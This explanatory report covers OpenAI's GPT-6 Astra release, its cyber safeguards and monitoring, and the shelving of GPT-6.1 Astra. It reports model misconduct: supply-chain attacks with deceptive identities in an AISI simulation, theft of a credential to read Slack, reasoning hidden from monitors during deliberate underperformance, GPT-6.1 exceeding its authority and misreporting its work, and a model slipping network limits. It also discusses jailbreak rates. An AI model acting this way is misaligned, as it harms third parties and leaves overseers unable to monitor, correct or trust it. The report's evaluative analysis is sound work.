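On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with extra safeguards. The model had reached OpenAI's highest level of cyber danger. Its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, gave up less easily on hard tasks, but it overstepped its instructions and misreported its work. On September 28 OpenAI said it was cancelling the successor's release because of this behavior.

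### Two causes of delay

OpenAI had slowed its work before it knew how capable Astra was. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were attempting ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI included some of the model's training in its two-week pause, which it used to isolate its training computers better, expand monitoring and strengthen alignment training. It resumed smaller-scale work first and restarted its large paused training run on August 28.

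The second cause was Astra's own test results. On August 7 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. Like Anthropic with Claude Opus 4, it strengthened its protections without waiting for proof that the model was dangerous. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and had monitors read the model's reasoning during training and testing. OpenAI voluntarily told the White House about the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. The government was still working out how it would review new models, and companies did not yet know who would carry out a review or how long it would take.

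### From the danger to the safeguards

A model reaches the Critical level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the evidence behind the finding of September 1. Experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to find a way to break into it. They supervised it for safety but could not offer ideas or steer its research. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of its usual defences, and Astra adapted the attack to the official version in another 12 hours. In a separate test, it took less than 12 hours to gain full control of a hardened operating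 system from an ordinary user's account.

Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of attacks on known flaws, but that result is weaker evidence because the model may have seen some of the flaws in training. In one task it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different one from memory.

The security company Irregular independently tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but reports no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's experts had shown success on two such targets, although the company's threshold refers to "many". OpenAI therefore read the threshold cautiously. Because this led to stronger safeguards, it did not need to be certain that Astra had met the threshold.

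After OpenAI accepted that Astra was dangerous, it had to decide whether the model's safeguards were adequate. Its framework allows it to release a Critical model if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Staff described the safeguards in an internal report, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leaders decided that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI published only a summary because some of the details could help attackers.

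Tests are less conclusive on this question, because a safeguard can withstand many attempts to defeat it and still fail later. Astra's safeguards also had to protect against both people misusing the model and the model attacking something without being asked.

### The limits on the release

OpenAI first released Astra to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its access programme for cybersecurity work. Paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were due to get access within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. A small group of testers got the advanced cyber abilities first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to more defenders through a tier called Daybreak Blue.

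Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept attack with its standard safeguards, and 92% in the Daybreak Blue tier. Defenders use these attacks to check whether a flaw is serious. The restrictions therefore remove most of this ability from ordinary accounts, but only if OpenAI vets applicants well and nobody steals a trusted account.

OpenAI also began monitoring the model for misaligned actions when customers use it, as it already did for internal use. The monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions as it works, and can pause or end a conversation. It does not cover one of OpenAI's older programming interfaces, where the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time. For some requests through another interface, it can raise an alert but cannot automatically pause the work. OpenAI warns that the monitor may miss misbehaviour or step in only after harm has occurred.

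### What the favourable figures show

OpenAI compared Astra mainly with GPT-5.6 Sol. The table gives some of the results, including one from Apollo Research, which tested a nearly final version.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused cyber requests disguised by jailbreaks | 59.0% | 91.5% |
| Attacked an off-limits target during a very hard exercise | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a warning, such as a denial of access | 64% | 19% |
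| Tried to get round an automatic reviewer that had blocked a command | 5% | 0% |
| Falsified data in a simulated research task (Apollo) | 36% | 0.17% |
| Serious misbehaviour flags in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

All of these results favour Astra, but Sol is an easy model to beat because it cheated so often in METR's tests. A large improvement over Sol suggests that OpenAI's training is moving in the right direction, but it is weaker evidence about whether Astra is safe enough.

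The jailbreak test used a fixed set of prompts that other AI models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. Sol was therefore bound to do badly, and the 32-point gap exaggerates how much harder Astra is to jailbreak in general. But half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate Astra's training data, so Astra had not simply learned to resist one attacker's style.

A refusal rate of 91.5% means that 8.5% of the attacks worked. If each new attack had that chance independently, someone who tried ten would have a 59% chance of at least one success. In practice, the attacker would also face classifiers, including ones that read the model's activations, and could lose their account. The test did not include these safeguards because it measured only the model's own refusals.

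Tests of the whole system were more relevant to the release. Four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak that both broke OpenAI's rules and left the model capable enough to be useful to an attacker. OpenAI's own search, which had access to the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop attacks, and the company added protections against them. OpenAI aims to make jailbreaks take an attacker considerable time and effort, and does not claim that they are impossible.

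OpenAI based the test of off-limits targets on the Hugging Face break-in. It took some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted a second copy of the answer in the surrounding computer system, where the model was not allowed to look. Stealing that copy was difficult, but easier than solving the problem. Sol attacked the planted target in 55.4% of runs, according to the system card. OpenAI's September 1 statement had given the figure as 56%. Astra never attacked the target, and it solved the assigned problem honestly in 1.3% of runs.

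OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a figure of 48% for Sol, and a later version of the test gave 59.6%. Astra's figure was zero both times. OpenAI says it did not build training exercises to resemble this test, although it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other training tasks. The zero is therefore fairly good evidence that Astra had learned something general about cheating. However, the test covered only two planted services, in unusually difficult exercises and without the safeguards that customers' versions have. It cannot show how Astra would treat every other kind of boundary.

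The coding simulation covered a wider range of work. OpenAI took 54,218 real tasks from its own staff and had each model continue from the same point. Its monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Searching for credentials was one of the few kinds of misbehaviour that became more common.

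Astra mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI counted only the tasks in which neither model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This only partly addresses the concern about test awareness because, as with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Apollo had three days for its tests, and Astra showed signs of recognising a test in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

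### Reasoning that became harder to monitor

OpenAI admitted on release day that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra often wrote less of its reasoning, and what it wrote was less likely to reveal misbehaviour.

Astra was also much better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning. When researchers gave the models instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, Astra followed them in 60.9% of medium-length cases and Sol in 16.1%. In one example, the researchers asked a history question and told the models to think about something else. Astra's written reasoning described sunlight on a wooden desk, but its answer was still correct. The UK's AISI found that, without any written reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a person about 31 minutes, while Sol's limit was under four minutes.

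These abilities could undermine safety tests. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading its reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably if the model attempted it.

This especially weakens evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability. OpenAI decided that Astra was below the Critical level in biology because the model scored below the threshold on all four current tests. Low scores support that conclusion only if the model performed as well as it could. Nothing suggests that Astra held back, and a version trained not to refuse got similar scores on the tests for which OpenAI reports both results. But OpenAI was less able to check this than it was with Sol.

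Monitors that could see Astra's actions as well as its reasoning did much better. When OpenAI told Astra to attack the planted target, such a monitor caught every successful attack, including some for which Astra had written no reasoning. Astra also seemed unable to hide a long chain of necessary reasoning inside unrelated text. Very destructive actions are therefore hard for it to conceal, but deliberate underperformance is easier to conceal because it can look like an honest mistake.

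OpenAI said it released Astra despite the decline because the model had better alignment results. This reasoning is partly circular, because the coding simulation relied on the model's written reasoning to identify misbehaviour. If Astra's reasoning reveals less, the model may receive fewer flags without behaving better. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious misbehaviour, it would have to catch only about 42% of Astra's for the two models to have misbehaved equally often. A drop that large seems unlikely for actions such as deleting data, which leave other traces, but a smaller drop could explain part of the improvement.

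*GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on LessWrong, objects that OpenAI treated some signs of better behavior as good news when they might be warning signs. A perfect score could come from a well-behaved model or from one that has learned what testers look for. This is a fair criticism of OpenAI's confidence, but if every good result counted against a model, no test could support a release. The objection applies less to results based on what the model did, such as leaving the planted target alone, than to those based on what it wrote.

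Axios quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying the company would need to strengthen its monitoring, perhaps by reading activations or getting models to write more. OpenAI also promised not to accept further decline "beyond a limit", which it did not specify, unless it found new ways to demonstrate alignment.

### The UK institute's contrary result

Astra did much worse in an AISI test that simulated a difficult cybersecurity exercise. In the exercise, earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra could not reach the real internet, and other AI models played the websites and people it contacted.

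In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra went outside the exercise and attacked the suppliers of open-source software, which many other programs depend on. It wrote malicious code, invented identities to deceive developers, and made useful contributions to a project to gain trust before submitting the malicious code. On September 28, AISI reported that Astra behaved this way more often than previous OpenAI models, which Mint identifies as GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

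The scenario was plausible. AISI had disclosed that in one of its own cyber tests, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations on the live internet. These occurred in 10 of 122 runs, which used several models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cyber classifiers switched off, took the other two.

OpenAI's and AISI's results can both be accurate because their tests gave the model different opportunities. In several of OpenAI's tests, the model had already received a signal to stop, such as a denial of access. AISI's instructions did not mention the internet. When AISI changed them to rule out internet access more explicitly, the attacks fell from 60 in 499 runs to 2 in 500. Astra may have become better at obeying stated limits while remaining too willing to assume that anything its instructions don't mention is allowed.

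This could reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an old model oversteps in 5% of situations with a stated limit and 4% of those without one, while a new model oversteps in 1% and 12% respectively.

| Share of test situations with a stated limit | Old model oversteps | New model oversteps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.9% | 2.1% |
| 10% | 4.1% | 10.9% |

The new model looks more than twice as safe as the earlier one in the first set of tests and more than twice as dangerous in the second. To predict behaviour after release, a developer needs to know how often customers will leave limits unstated. This is probably common, since nobody lists everything an agent must not do.

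This cannot be the whole explanation, because nobody had told Astra to leave OpenAI's planted target alone either. Stealing an answer from the testing system closely resembles the cheating that OpenAI had penalised in training. The model may have treated tampering with an outside project more like a legitimate way to solve the exercise.

Astra may also have recognised that AISI's world was simulated. It often considered the possibility and sometimes pointed out mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only because it knew that nobody could be hurt, the result is weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. Recognising a test could also have made Astra behave better in OpenAI's tests, so it could help explain both results. But a model can be wrong about whether a system is simulated, and AISI notes that models from other companies had called real systems simulated before attacking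 them. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) quotes a post by Robert Kirk, who leads AISI's alignment red team, in which he wrote that Astra "still attacks, including targets it stated were real".

OpenAI published AISI's main findings in the system card alongside its own, more favourable ones. On September 9 it revised the card to emphasise that a test without failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings. OpenAI relied on monitoring and cyber safeguards to catch what alignment training had missed. AISI's simulation did not fully represent them. OpenAI did not withdraw Astra after AISI published the comparison with earlier models. The next day it updated the card with information about "dots", a new line of always-on agents that run on Astra.

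Keeping the model on sale was defensible if the monitors would have stopped such attacks, which involve many visible steps over a long period. The best check would have been to rerun AISI's scenario with the full safeguards on and report how often an attack still succeeded. Neither the system card nor the reports of AISI's finding give that figure. Meanwhile, customers could reduce the risk by telling the model explicitly what was off limits, as AISI's second set of runs shows.

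### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October and build it into ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent. The Wall Street Journal reported on September 28, the day before OpenAI's developer conference, that the company had dropped the plan. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

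The model sometimes continued tasks without asking the user for permission and used outside tools when this could be unsafe. In some tests it also misreported what it had done. These faults are worse together, because a user who does not know that an agent has overstepped cannot correct the damage or tighten its permissions.

At the same time, NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model had improved on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", the tendency to stop before a hard task is finished. Jain described a trade-off between making the model persistent and keeping it within its authority. In Digital Trends' summary, Jain said the right balance is still difficult to find.

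Users want an agent to get past some obstacles and respect others. Suppose 80 out of 100 obstacles are ordinary faults, such as a broken link, and 20 are limits on what the agent may do. An agent that pushes past half of each kind overcomes 40 faults and breaks 10 limits. If training makes it push past 90% of each, it overcomes 72 faults but breaks 18 limits. More persistence alone increases both numbers. To overcome 72 faults and break only two limits, for example, the agent has to get better at telling faults from limits.

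GPT-6 Astra seems to have improved in this way, since it was more capable than Sol and less likely to ignore a warning. GPT-6.1 Astra was more persistent than GPT-6 Astra, but also more likely to ignore a warning. OpenAI said it would investigate the cause and use the same underlying model to develop later versions.

The release rule helps explain why OpenAI could release one model and withhold the next. GPT-6 Astra was a large advance, so there was much to lose by delaying it further. By late September customers already had it, and withholding GPT-6.1 denied them only an improvement. GPT-6 also did better than its predecessor on most alignment tests, whereas GPT-6.1 did worse than GPT-6. A developer that releases a model with known regressions has to explain why customers should not keep the old one.

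The decision still had a commercial cost. Jackson notes that some users promised to switch to Anthropic and that OpenAI had to give up a new model just before its conference. Jackson acknowledges the suspicion that a company can attract attention and investors by calling its own model too dangerous to sell, but points to signs that investors were reacting badly to news about unsafe models. When OpenAI released its GPT-4o update in April 2025, it had no test for the behaviour that went wrong. This time it had measured the behaviour and blocked the launch because of the result, as it had promised to do after the GPT-4o update.

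Press reports of the decision give no scores or pass mark, so outsiders cannot tell by how much GPT-6.1 missed the standard. They also cannot tell whether the model would still have been shelved if it had been a larger advance.

A model withheld from customers can still be unsafe inside the company. Jain said that OpenAI wants its development to be safe everywhere but has "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. An incident on September 20 happened during training, so no decision about a public launch could have prevented it. A different OpenAI model, which was supposed to train without internet access, got through a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but that OpenAI stopped the training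 run only about two and a half hours later. The company then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had added protections.

### The regression in GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the model scored about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, it more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked its work, such as a missing file.

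This resembles one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1's release, since both give the user a misleading account of the work. Several differences could explain why OpenAI accepted it in GPT-6.2. GPT-6.1 had also exceeded its authority, which can do direct damage, while GPT-6.2 had become better at avoiding improper actions. Failing to mention a missing file is usually less serious than falsely denying an action, though it can matter a great deal if the file held half the data for a financial report. Extra instructions in Codex also provided a partial remedy by substantially reducing the omissions.

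The remedy helps only where those instructions apply. Suppose the new model leaves out obstacles in 8% of tasks, compared with 4% for the old one, and the instructions prevent three-quarters of the omissions. Codex users would see omissions in 2% of tasks, fewer than with the old model. Developers who build their own products on the model would still see them in 8% unless they wrote similar instructions.

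These reasons make the release look reasonable, but they are reconstructed after the fact. OpenAI had not published which regressions it would tolerate, so outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 had failed or whether OpenAI lowered the standard after losing a month of sales. The company could have avoided this doubt by stating beforehand, for example, that it would accept no increase in unauthorised actions but would accept a small increase in omissions if a tested remedy covered all its products.

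### Whether a company should decide alone

Jackson agrees with OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 but thinks the company should not have been the one to make it. OpenAI had repeatedly failed to contain its models during development, and it seems to have waited weeks before telling Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. It also profits from having the best model on the market. Even if OpenAI continues to act responsibly, a competitor could take advantage of its delay. Jackson therefore wants governments to be able to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

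The disagreement between OpenAI and Anthropic that August supports this argument. OpenAI paused some of its work, while Anthropic said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Either company may have been right about its own models. But the public had no common standard for judging them, the federal review both companies faced was voluntary, and nobody had published its details.

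Jackson wants someone besides OpenAI to be able to block a release too. A reader replied under Jackson's article that only OpenAI can decide not to release the model, because OpenAI made it. The reader is right that a developer can always keep a model to itself, but a government could also have the power to block a release that the company wanted. It could use that power without ever forcing the company to release a model.

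A better reply is that a second judge is useful only if it is competent and fast enough. Government testers depend on the developer for access and often have little time. AISI could not complete its tests of how well monitors catch Astra during long tasks, and it published its comparison with earlier models 25 days after the release. AISI's July tests had let agents act against real people, so public bodies can make the same mistakes as companies. A slow review would also delay models that help defenders repair flaws.

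How much a second reviewer helps depends on its independence. If a company wrongly approves 10% of unsafe models and a reviewer catches half of those, 5% of unsafe models reach the public. If the reviewer mostly reads the company's own test results, it will tend to miss the same models, and the figure will stay closer to 10%. AISI's simulation is a good argument for independent review because it revealed a weakness that OpenAI's own tests missed. However, AISI had no power to delay the launch, and OpenAI had no duty to wait for the comparison.

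Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, considered OpenAI's August pause a legitimate effort. But he told Axios that how long such efforts last will depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for companies to verify alignment. A government could relieve some of the market pressure by holding competitors to the same standard. But it would have the same difficulty verifying alignment, and would need its own tests and access to the model well before launch to do better than the company.
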